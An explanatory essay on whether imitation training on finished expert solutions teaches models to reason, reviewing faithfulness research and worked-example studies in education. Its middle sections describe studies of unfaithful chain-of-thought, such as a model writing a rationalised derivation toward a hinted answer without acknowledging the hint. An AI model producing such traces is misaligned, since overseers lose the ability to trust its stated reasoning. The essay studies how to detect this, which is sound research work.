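# Does Training on Finished Expert Work Produce Conclusions Without Reasoning?

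## What counts as a conclusion without reasoning?

Large language models get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Developers who want a model to do expert work in mathematics, medicine or programming usually begin by collecting what experts have produced. Most of what they can collect is finished work. A published proof omits the approaches that failed, and a medical record gives the diagnosis but often little of the deliberation behind it. A model trained on such examples might learn to reason as the expert did, or it might learn only to state the kind of conclusion an expert states, getting familiar cases right without reasoning about them. Education researchers ask a similar question about students who study solved exercises.

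"Without reasoning" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for all.

### One problem, three kinds of training data

The product 12 × 34 is small enough to show what different training examples contain.

- Answer-only data pairs the problem with its answer and nothing else: "12 × 34 = 408".
- Finished-solution data shows the steps as an expert would publish them: "12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408".
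- Process data also shows why the solver took each step, and sometimes the attempts that failed: "34 is awkward, but multiplying by 4 and by 30 is easy, so split it. 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which makes 408. Check with a nearby product: 12 × 35 = 420, and taking away one 12 gives 408."

The finished solution is complete as arithmetic, but a reader who did not already know the method would have to guess where 48 and 360 came from, and why the solution splits 34 into 4 and 30 rather than 17 and 17. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product to illustrate training text that includes the partial products, and compares such text with text that contains only the two numbers and the answer.

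### What imitation training rewards

Imitation training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make the example text more probable. Write x for the problem and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the successive pieces, or tokens, of the example text y. Training raises the following quantity, summed over all the examples:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

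Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the problem and the example text so far.

If each number is one token, the formula for answer-only data reduces to a single term, log p(408 | 12 × 34), which doesn't include 48, 360 or any other intermediate step. If the model gives 408 a probability of 0.9, the term is about −0.105, whether the model multiplied, retrieved a stored answer, or combined a rough estimate with a guess at the last digit. The model may still have worked through the steps, since computing may be the easiest way to get many different products right, but the formula does not require them.

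With finished-solution data the steps get terms of their own (leaving out the plus and equals signs):

log p(48 | 12 × 34) + log p(360 | 12 × 34, 48) + log p(408 | 12 × 34, 48, 360)

Now the model has to write the steps. But the last term still has the problem in it. A model can reach 408 by adding 48 and 360, or by some other route straight from 12 and 34, and the score is the same. Process data has the same hole one level up. "So split it" is more text to predict, and a model can learn to produce the sentence while its choice of 4 and 30 comes from somewhere else. Finally, the sum runs over the training examples only, so it puts no direct price on errors elsewhere. (Reinforcement learning differs in that it scores text the model itself wrote.)

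### Three failures

Each of those gaps in the formula leaves room for a different failure.

In one sense, a conclusion lacks reasoning when the model gives it without working out any intermediate step, in writing or internally. The simplest case is a stored association between "12 × 34" and "408". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes the counterpart for factual questions. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, a model can retrieve the author and then the birthplace, or it can rely on a direct association between the title and the town. That association is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training problems without the computation the task requires.

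Another is an unfaithful trace. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it did not determine that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4. Text written to reach an answer the writer already had is a rationalised trace.

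The last is brittle success, in which a model solves problems like those it trained on but fails when they change in ways that should not matter. Pan and colleagues cite models that did arithmetic without written steps by treating every operation as if order were irrelevant. This worked while the problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

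These failures can come apart, and schoolbook multiplication shows how. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Four imaginary models might handle the problem like this:

| Imaginary model | Computes intermediate values? | Trace determines the answer? | Accurate on new problems? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
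| Works the columns internally, writes only 408 | Yes | No trace | Yes |
| Writes 48 + 360, takes 408 from an internal column calculation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stores all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers | No | No trace | Not beyond two digits |
| Writes out the columns and follows them, but never carries | Yes | Yes | Only if no column reaches 10 |

The model that never carries gets 12 × 23 = 276 right, because that problem needs no carrying, but it gives 308 for 12 × 34 instead of 408. Its trace accurately shows how it reached both answers, even though the rule it follows is wrong.

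The columns of the table are not fully independent, because a model that actually follows its written steps has done some intermediate computation, part of it on the page. For hard problems, the page may be the only place it can do that computation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many dependent steps it can chain silently, as Pan and colleagues explain, but it can chain more by writing steps down.

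Faithfulness itself also divides. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning the information travels P → C → A, and a shortcut runs P → A directly. They ask three things of a trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
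- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is near zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, "48 + 360" is sufficient for 408 no matter how the model got there. Whether it was necessary is a causal question, which requires an intervention to answer because reading the trace can't settle it.

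### Probing the activations

Researchers look for missing computation by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a second, usually much smaller model that learns to predict some property from these activations.

Bai and colleagues probed models trained to multiply. The models write the units digit first, and each digit depends on a running total, which is the sum of the products in that column plus the carry. The probe is a single list of weights w, fitted so that w · h is close to the running total, where h is the list of activations. In the tens column of 12 × 34, the total is 10 but the model writes only 0, which would also fit a total of 0 or 20. If the probe recovers 10 from the activations at that point, the activations contain more information than the digit about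 to be written.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could extract a property with high accuracy even though the task did not need it. The probe may also have learned to work out the property itself, or memorised its examples. Belinkov describes checking for memorisation by training the same probe on randomised labels and seeing whether it still does well. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a candidate answer in its trace, even one it will go on to reject, its activations must carry what is needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect a decision can therefore be detecting only the next word.

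Failed probes are no easier to interpret, because a different probe may still recover the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to recover models' final answers partway through long traces. Simple linear probes did little better than chance, but probes that pooled activations across many positions succeeded.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes two methods. Erasure removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. If performance drops, the erased information probably mattered, provided that the erasure removed nothing else. If performance holds, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the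 answer. Patching moves the relevant part of the activations from one problem into another. If researchers patch the tens total from 12 × 34 into a run on 12 × 23, a model that uses the total should write 0 in the tens place instead of 7. The result depends on the layer and position chosen, so a patch that has no effect may have been in the wrong place.

### Altering a written step

A more direct test for unfaithful traces is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a problem in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. The experimenters then had a language model insert a mistake, changing 24% to 20%, and let the original model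 continue from there. It computed 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so the altered step had changed its answer. In a variant, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences did not determine it.

In the running example, one would change 360 to 350 and see whether 408 becomes 398. If it stays at 408, the model may have ignored its steps, or it may have read the bad step and corrected it without writing the correction. Barez and colleagues describe traces that give a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later use the correct 13 without comment. The written step may also have been one of several redundant routes to the answer. A changed answer is better evidence that the step mattered, though Barez and colleagues warn that the model might never have written the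 edited trace itself, so its behaviour could change for reasons unrelated to the step's content. Even if the answer depends on one step, the trace may leave out other things that mattered. Lanham and colleagues concede that they have no separate access to the model's real process, so they cannot check the test's results against it.

### Planting a hint

The hint test measures faithfulness by changing the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line saying that a Stanford professor favours some other option. In the cases where the model switches to the professor's option, a judge, normally another language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of these cases in which it does. *CRoS* (2026) uses a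 stricter version, with wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model otherwise answers correctly, so the model is unlikely to have reached the hinted answer by luck or through an error of its own.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled many traces for each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to about 0.9 for one model. Hints in metadata still went mostly unmentioned, so incompleteness explains only some of the omissions.

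Some of this is a dispute about how to define a faithful trace. Suppose a planted hint gives 12 × 34 as 418, and the model writes "48 + 370 = 418" without mentioning the hint. The false 370 may well have determined the answer, and if so, the trace is faithful in the narrow sense that its written steps led to the answer. Barez and colleagues also require a trace to disclose every critical cause, and this one fails that standard because it omits the hint that led the model to write 370. Anyone quoting a hint-test score should say which definition they are using.

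The score also depends on which classifier is used to judge the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared classifiers on the same task, and one model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. The score depends on the type of hint as well. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six types and found that acknowledgement rates varied between them. Even a perfect score would apply only to the planted hint. It would not show whether the written steps contributed to the answer on an ordinary problem with no hint.

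*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that tests of this sort, which examine only outputs, can establish only that a model's explanation is consistent. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, the experimenter has learned that the real process depends on that input. This seems right, but the experimenter learns only that one dependency and little about the computation between input and output.

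### Changing the problem

Testing for brittleness requires neither access to the model's internals nor a reasoning trace. The experimenter changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the premises or the particular numbers, or makes the problem longer, and compares accuracy. Most of the effort goes into choosing the changes, because a poor choice can miss the flaw. For example, a model that adds without carrying would get every answer right on a test set in which no column reaches 10.

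High accuracy on new problems doesn't establish how a model reached its answers, because a broader shortcut may cover the new cases or the training text may have contained them. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a sound method either. A model that uses one and gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step problem correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). People who understand multiplication also slip on six-digit products. The wrong answers are often more informative than the score. A model that never carries will give 308 for 12 × 34 every time, whereas occasional slips in a sound method will produce varied errors.

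## Do people learn better when a solution's reasoning is shown?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how much explanation to print beside a solved exercise. Their basic material is the worked example, a problem presented with its solution steps. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, reproduce a typical one. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and the student must find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one without replacement. The solution states that 3 of the 5 balls are red and 2 of the remaining 4 are white, then multiplies 3/5 by 2/4 to get 3/10. It doesn't explain why one multiplies the fractions instead of adding them. As training text for a language model, it would count as finished-solution data.

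### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper reported five algebra experiments that went against the assumption, once held by many educators, that students learn to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them. The first experiment compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. This fitted the idea that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas, remembered patterns that let a solver recognise a type of problem and recall what to do with it.

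The other four experiments tested whether worked examples build schemas faster than practice does. Students in the example groups alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one. Manson and Ayres explain that the experimenters included problems to solve because they expected students who only read solutions to lose motivation. Students finished the examples much faster than others finished conventional problems, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. According to Matuschak's reading notes, when study time was held equal, the example groups took about half the time to solve problems and made a fifth of the errors.

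But the gain appeared only on test problems with the same structure as the ones studied. We would expect this pattern from students who had learned particular procedures and few general rules, though it is not quite brittleness, because a problem with a different structure needs a different solution. Sweller and Cooper thought that general rules might come only with much more practice on a wider range of problems.

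Later results showed broader benefits. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, describe a 1994 classroom study by Carroll in which high school students learned to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into expressions such as x − 5. One group studied 12 worked examples, each followed by a problem to solve, while the other group solved all 24 as problems. The example group made fewer errors on immediate and delayed tests, including on transfer problems, and needed less help from the teacher.

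### The working-memory explanation

The usual explanation is that searching for a solution uses up working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance* (Van Gog, Paas and Van Merriënboer, 2006) cites a limit of about seven items, and considerably fewer when a person has to process the items as well as hold them.

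Suppose a novice has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. The novice looks for a difference between the equation and the goal, tries an operation that might reduce it, and has to keep track of all this at once. That leaves little capacity for noticing that "multiply by c, then subtract b" works for every equation of this form. Someone reading the solution can focus on that pattern because they don't have to search for the steps.

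Cognitive load theory, the framework behind this account, divides the demands on working memory into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the number of interacting parts in the task. Extraneous load comes from poorly designed instruction or unhelpful activity, such as blind search. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning.

Some evidence for the theory comes from worked examples that failed. As Atkinson and colleagues recount, Tarmizi and Sweller gave students geometry solutions with the explanations printed apart from the diagram. These students did no better than students who had solved problems instead, and they were slower on the test. When the experimenters moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped. So printing the steps is not enough if matching the text to the diagram takes up the mental capacity that this frees.

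Worked examples may look good because the comparison group gets no help. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, in *The worked-example effect*, therefore compared them with problem solving under a computer tutor. In their first experiment, students with examples reached a comparable level of procedural skill in less time, which is a weaker result than better learning.

This gives little reason to expect the same advantage in a language model. Worked examples help people by sparing them the search for a solution, which imitation training never requires of a model.

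### How large is the effect?

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.48.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary. If M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the example group and the comparison group, then

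g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

where s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N students in total. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.48 means that the average student in the example group outscores about 68% of the comparison group.

The effects vary widely around the average. On an earlier poster from the same project, which covered 49 studies, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues reported 185 effects ranging from −1.80 to 4.66, with 41 below zero. Their I², the estimated share of variation between results that goes beyond chance differences between samples, was 94.46%. A teacher can expect worked examples to help on average, but the effect in any particular class may be far from 0.48.

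Barbieri and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones. This is only weak evidence against including failed attempts in process data. A deliberately wrong solution written for an exercise is different from an expert's record of an approach that didn't work, and the type of example made no significant difference in the poster's analysis.

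They also found that worked examples had a smaller effect when paired with self-explanation prompts, which ask students to explain the steps to themselves. This finding is more surprising because psychologists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

### Students who supply the missing reasons

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied three solved problems from a mechanics textbook. In one problem, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The second line of the solution treats the knot as "the body" without explanation. The reason is that the three forces meet at the knot, and since the knot is at rest, they must cancel. A student who misses this may not know which object to choose when the next problem looks different.

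The students then solved 12 problems modelled on the examples and 7 from the end of the chapter. Chi and colleagues divided the students into the four who did best, averaging 82%, and the four who did worst, averaging 46%, and went back to the recordings.

| Average per student | Stronger four | Weaker four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks noting a failure to understand, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |
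| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Parts of Newton's laws stated before the examples (of 12) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| New parts stated while explaining the examples | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The students who understood more also said more often that they did not understand. Three of the four stronger students stopped at the line about the knot, compared with none of the four weaker students. Later, when they were stuck on a problem, the weaker students reread the example from its first line, about 13 lines at a time, apparently looking for an equation to copy. The stronger students went to a particular equation or diagram and read fewer than two lines.

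The study can't establish that explaining caused the learning, because it had only eight students, and they were grouped by the same scores that the explanations were supposed to predict. Lee and Anderson also point out that the stronger students spent longer on the examples. They describe a 1997 study by Renkl that controlled for time and still found better results among students who explained the principles or tried to predict the next step. But the students who predicted steps knew more to begin with, so explaining may partly be a sign of prior knowledge.

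All eight students read the same finished solutions but learned different things from them. Some reconstructed reasons that the text left out, using physics they had read earlier in the chapter. So the gaps in a training example don't determine what a learner will take from it. A language model might also work out why the solution treats the knot as the body, if that made the following lines easier to predict.

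The weaker students might have done better if someone had made them explain. Lee and Anderson report a classroom experiment by Aleven and Koedinger in which students using a geometry tutor had to name the principle behind each step they took. They understood more, and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems, than students who only solved the problems. But the tutor told them whether they had named the right principle, which most worksheets can't do. Van Gog and her co-authors note that students often explain badly on their own.

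This may be why prompts did poorly in the meta-analysis. The studies with prompts may also have differed from those without them in other ways, since the meta-analysis compared separate studies that weren't randomly assigned to use prompts.

### Printing the reasons in the example

If learners need reasons and can't always produce good ones, worked examples can supply them. Van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer (2004) argued for this in *Process-Oriented Worked Examples*. They called ordinary worked examples product-oriented because these give the steps to the solution but not the rationale for them. A process-oriented example adds the "why", the principles that make a step correct, and the "how", the strategy an expert uses to choose it.

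They expected the main benefit on far-transfer problems, which have a different structure from the training problems, so the student has to decide which parts of the procedure still apply. Knowing what each part is for ought to help with that. Near-transfer problems differ from the training problems only on the surface, so a memorised procedure still works. Reading the extra text would take effort, but that effort would be germane load, and the worked-out solution would have freed the capacity for it.

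This is close to the comparison between finished-solution data and process data, except that process-oriented examples contain no failed attempts. Their explanations are also tidy accounts written for teaching, not transcripts of an expert thinking.

### The circuit experiment

Van Gog and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 on 61 first-year electrotechnics students at vocational schools, aged 17 on average. The students had learned basic circuit laws but had never looked for faults. They trained on six simulated circuits for up to three minutes each.

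One circuit had a 12-volt source and three parallel branches with resistors of 6, 6 and 3 kilohms. By Ohm's law, the branches should carry 2, 2 and 4 milliamps, for a total of 8. The meter showed 2 and 2 in the first two branches, almost nothing in the third, and a total of 4. The product-oriented example contained these figures, the conclusion that the third resistor was "open" (no current could pass through it), the repair, and a new measurement. The process-oriented example added a general strategy of working out what the circuit should do, measuring what it does, comparing the two, and always measuring again after a repair. It also included principles, such as that near-zero current in one branch means very high resistance there, probably because the resistor is open.

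Two other groups had to find the faults themselves, and only one of them was given the strategy and principles to read. All four groups then took a test of three near-transfer and three far-transfer problems.

| Training | Mental effort in training (1–9) | Near transfer (max. 3.33) | Far transfer (max. 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with steps only | 4.01 | 2.25 | 1.40 |
| Examples with steps, why and how | 5.10 | 1.98 | 1.21 |
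| Problems only | 5.22 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| Problems with why and how | 5.98 | 1.68 | 1.13 |

Students who had seen solutions did better on both kinds of transfer, which is the expected worked-example effect. Adding the why and how to the solutions raised effort during both training and the test but did not raise scores. The group that saw only the steps had the highest averages in the table and spent the least time on training.

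Adding the explanations to the examples had an effect of about g = −0.46 on far transfer, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. That is as large as the average benefit of worked examples, but negative. However, the two groups had only 16 and 14 students, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 0.3, so the result doesn't show that the explanations did harm. A small benefit remains possible, though a large one looks unlikely.

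A far-transfer problem had a faulty voltage source, a kind of fault that never came up in training. The process text included the principle for spotting it: if no current flows anywhere, something outside the branches is open. Students who had read the text still had no measurable advantage on the far-transfer problems.

Van Gog and colleagues offer two explanations. The process text was long and separate from the diagram, so it may have split students' attention. Alternatively, the principles may have added too many interacting ideas for novices to handle at once. The researchers had planned to have students think aloud, which might have helped decide between these explanations, but they dropped the plan after a pilot with four students produced very poor recordings.

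Both explanations are plausible, but they reveal a weakness in the theory. They treat extra effort as a sign of extraneous or intrinsic load, although before the experiment it was supposed to be a sign of germane load. A single rating of mental effort can't distinguish the three, so the theory could have accommodated either result. Another possible explanation is that the students already knew some of the principles, because they had spent the previous four and a half months on circuits.

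### Later tests of added explanations

Wong, Adesope and Carbonneau (2019), in *Process- and Product-Oriented Worked Examples and Self-Explanations to Improve Learning Performance*, made the same comparison in ordinary mathematics lessons. They taught 122 sixth graders to find the areas of triangles and composite figures, using examples with or without explanations, and again found no significant difference. However, every student also had to answer self-explanation prompts, which might have led students whose examples had no explanations to work out the reasons for themselves.

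A meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl, which Wong and colleagues summarise, partly fits that reading. Added explanations helped when students had no self-explanation prompts, but the benefit disappeared when students had prompts. However, the difference between the 8 studies without prompts and the 20 with them was not statistically significant.

Some results are positive. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and Reiser on comma use, in which seventh and eighth graders learned more from examples with explanations, self-explanation prompts, or both than from examples alone. Perhaps explanations matter more there because it is hard to infer the rule from a correctly punctuated sentence. In the circuit example, the calculation already shows much of the logic. Timing may matter too. *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples* (Van Gog, 2006) summarises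 a later experiment on the order of examples, which found an early benefit from process information that did not last.

Students may also learn less from reading a reason than from producing one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that early research compared students who explained with students who had no explanation, so it could not separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the explanation's content. When researchers gave some students explanations and had others generate their own, preliminary results favoured generating them.

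### What about bare answers?

Every worked example in these experiments showed steps, including the product-oriented ones. In the circuit experiment, the group that did best had seen the calculation, the measurements and the diagnosis. The experiment compared finished solutions with explained ones and had no group that saw only a conclusion, such as "the third resistor is open", so it is not evidence that people learn just as well without the reasoning.

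Schools use answers without worked solutions, usually at the back of the textbook. In the early chapters of their study, Chi and colleagues gave students who got a numerical problem wrong the correct final answer and a reference to the relevant pages. Students saw a worked solution only if they failed again. Because every student followed this procedure, it can't show how much the answer alone contributed.

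In a 1987 study by Zhu and Simon, which Lee and Anderson describe, students learned to factor quadratic expressions without lectures, some from worked examples and some by solving problems. The problem solvers could check their answers, and they learned about as much as the others. But the design helped them a good deal, since they could already factor whole numbers and the researchers had ordered the problems to require little trial and error. As Lee and Anderson put it, someone who solves a problem correctly has in effect produced a worked example.

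When students are less carefully prepared, the outcome seems to depend on how much they practice. Brunstein and colleagues, also in Lee and Anderson's review, had college students learn to solve algebra-like problems in an unfamiliar graphical notation. One group got no instruction and had to learn from the consequences of its own actions. It made the most errors at first and the fewest by the end. When the researchers cut the practice to a quarter, about half the uninstructed students wanted to quit, and the rest did worse than the students who got instruction.

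People can learn a procedure that nobody has shown them if they get enough feedback on their own attempts. Imitation training on answer-only data involves no such attempts. A closer human comparison would be a student who reads a long list of multiplication problems with their answers and then has to multiply numbers that were not on the list.

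## Why can the same help hurt a more advanced learner?

A student can begin by studying solutions and later solve problems alone, but someone has to decide when to make that switch. Psychologists who varied the timing found that some students, usually those who knew more to begin with, learned less when they got more help.

### Fading

Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, gave students a problem about a photographer who blurs 40% of his pictures and, independently, forgets the flash in 10% of them. What is the chance that a picture is flawless? One solution takes three steps:

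1. The chance that the picture is sharp is 1 − 2/5 = 3/5.
2. The chance that he remembered the flash is 1 − 1/10 = 9/10.
3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 9/10 = 27/50.

Fading removes these steps over a series of problems with the same structure but different stories and numbers. Forward fading removes the first step first, and backward fading removes the last step first. The usual alternative is example-problem pairs, which alternate complete examples with problems the learner solves alone. The table shows which steps the learner has to supply.

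| Task | Forward fading | Backward fading | Example-problem pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Step 1 | Step 3 | All |
| 3 | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 2 and 3 | None |
| 4 | All | All | All |

In backward fading, the learner starts by multiplying 3/5 by 9/10, with both numbers already on the page. In forward fading, the learner starts by finding the 3/5 and then reads the rest. With pairs, the learner must produce a whole solution after seeing only one. All three schedules leave out six of the twelve steps, so learners practice the same amount in a different arrangement.

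Renkl and colleagues first compared backward fading with pairs in two ninth-grade classes of 20 and 15 students, from the lowest track of German schools. The students calculated electricity costs, such as the monthly bill for an aluminium furnace. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned 54 psychology students in Mississippi to forward fading or pairs. These students solved probability problems on a computer that showed the correct step after each attempt.

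| Average test score (%) | Fading | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School students, near transfer | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| School students, far transfer | 36.3 | 21.1 |
| University students, near transfer | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| University students, far transfer | 38.7 | 43.4 |

Both near-transfer differences were statistically significant, but neither far-transfer difference was. The school result would be weak on its own because only one class used each method and one of the researchers taught both classes, but the second experiment had neither problem.

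In one far-transfer question, a traffic light is green 70% of the time, and students had to find the chance that a driver gets through in the morning but has to stop in the evening. The answer is 0.7 × 0.3, so a student who has learned to subtract both figures from 1 before multiplying will get it wrong. Fading taught the procedure better, but there is no sign that it taught students when to change it.

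Renkl and colleagues think this is because fading works by preventing mistakes. During training, the university students in the fading group got 66% of their missing steps right, compared with 52% in the other group. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the near-transfer advantage disappeared. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since students who pick up a procedure quickly will make fewer mistakes in training and on the test. The limit itself has better support. *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* describes fading as reliably helping near transfer but not far transfer.

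### Fading at each learner's pace

A fixed schedule removes the next step whether or not the learner managed the last one. In adaptive fading, the pace depends on the learner's performance. Under one simple rule, the next problem has one more step missing if the learner supplied the missing steps correctly, and the same number missing if the learner made a mistake.

Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, tested adaptive fading in a laboratory and then in a classroom. They compared three versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students as they solve problems. The standard version had no worked examples, the second had examples that faded on a fixed schedule, and the third faded examples according to how well each student understood them. In both experiments, students learned most with adaptive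 fading and least with the standard tutor.

According to LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, the designers hoped for fewer mistakes and also expected early examples to leave students more attention for explaining the steps to themselves. This may be why the adaptive version tracked students' understanding of the examples as well as their correct answers.

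A fixed schedule for withdrawing help can be too slow for some students, as well as too fast for others. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reports an experiment by Reisslein that compared slow fading, fast fading and an immediate switch to problem solving. Students with little prior knowledge did better with slow fading than with fast fading, by 1.30 standard deviations, while students with more knowledge did worse, by 0.47. Compared with an immediate switch, slow fading left the first group 0.51 better off and the second 0.42 worse off. If these figures are exact, the beginners did worse with fast fading than with no fading at all. That is hard to explain, so the exact sizes may not mean much, but in both comparisons beginners did better with slow fading and more advanced students did worse.

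### Expertise reversal

Kalyuga and others call this pattern expertise reversal. Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in a narrow class of tasks, so the "experts" are seldom experts in the ordinary sense. By this definition, a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding.

*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes a small example that Kalyuga and Sweller published in 2004. The experimenters took 42 Year 9 students who were learning coordinate geometry at a girls' school in Sydney and divided them at the median score on a pretest. Within each half, some students solved eight problems, while others got the same eight with full solutions to the first, third, fifth and seventh.

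Kalyuga reports that, on average, less knowledgeable students who studied examples scored 1.20 standard deviations higher than those who only practised, while more knowledgeable students who studied examples scored 0.36 lower. If scores follow bell curves, the average student who studied examples outscored about 88% of the practice group among the less knowledgeable, but only about 36% among the more knowledgeable.

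He-Yueya and colleagues point out that the negative result was not statistically significant. With about ten students in each group, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −1.2 to 0.5. But the gap between the two effects was significant. So the experiment gives good evidence that examples helped one half of the students much more than the other, but only weak evidence that they held anyone back.

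Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller provided better evidence for a real reversal in experiments that tested the same people as beginners and again after several sessions of intensive training. Using the same people largely removes the concern that students with high and low pretest scores might differ in motivation or general ability.

| More help compared with less help | Effect at first | Effect after training |
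| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations embedded in a wiring diagram, or the diagram alone (fault-finding) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagrams with narration, or the diagrams alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples, or problem solving (programs for relay circuits) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples, or exploration (equations for relay circuits) | 0.69 | −0.33 |

In each comparison, the help was less useful after training, and in three of the four its effect turned negative. In the wiring experiment, the trained participants also rated the diagram alone as easier to learn from.

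The effect sizes in the table are probably too large to expect elsewhere. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Among learners with little prior knowledge, the average benefit of extra help was 0.505, smaller than any of the initial effects in the table.

### The redundancy explanation

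According to cognitive load theory, the extra help becomes redundant. A worked example can show beginners what to do next, but advanced learners can rely on schemas they have already built. Kalyuga suggests that advanced learners who also get the example must reconcile two sources of guidance. Someone who was about to calculate 0.6 × 0.9 has to stop, read "3/5 × 9/10", recognise it as the same calculation, and find their place again. This takes up working memory that they could have used to learn something new.

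In an experiment that Kalyuga reviews, Yeung and colleagues gave readers definitions of unfamiliar words, either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words, but university students understood it better with the glossary. People who know a word can ignore a glossary entry more easily than a definition in the middle of the passage. The time students spent on the definitions supported this explanation.

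However, the extra help may make advanced learners passive rather than overload them. McNamara and colleagues found that knowledgeable readers of a science text did better on inference and problem-solving questions when the text explained less. They thought the gaps made these readers process the text more actively, much as the stronger physics students had supplied reasons that their textbook left out. But Kalyuga notes that advanced learners in similar experiments reported less mental load with the shorter materials. This is some evidence for redundancy, though such ratings are as ambiguous as those in the circuit experiment.

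Students who already knew the method may also have learned less from examples because they got less practice. In the Sydney experiment, the students with examples had four problems to solve and the others had eight. All these effects are relative, so a negative number means that students learned less than they would have with less help, not that they got worse.

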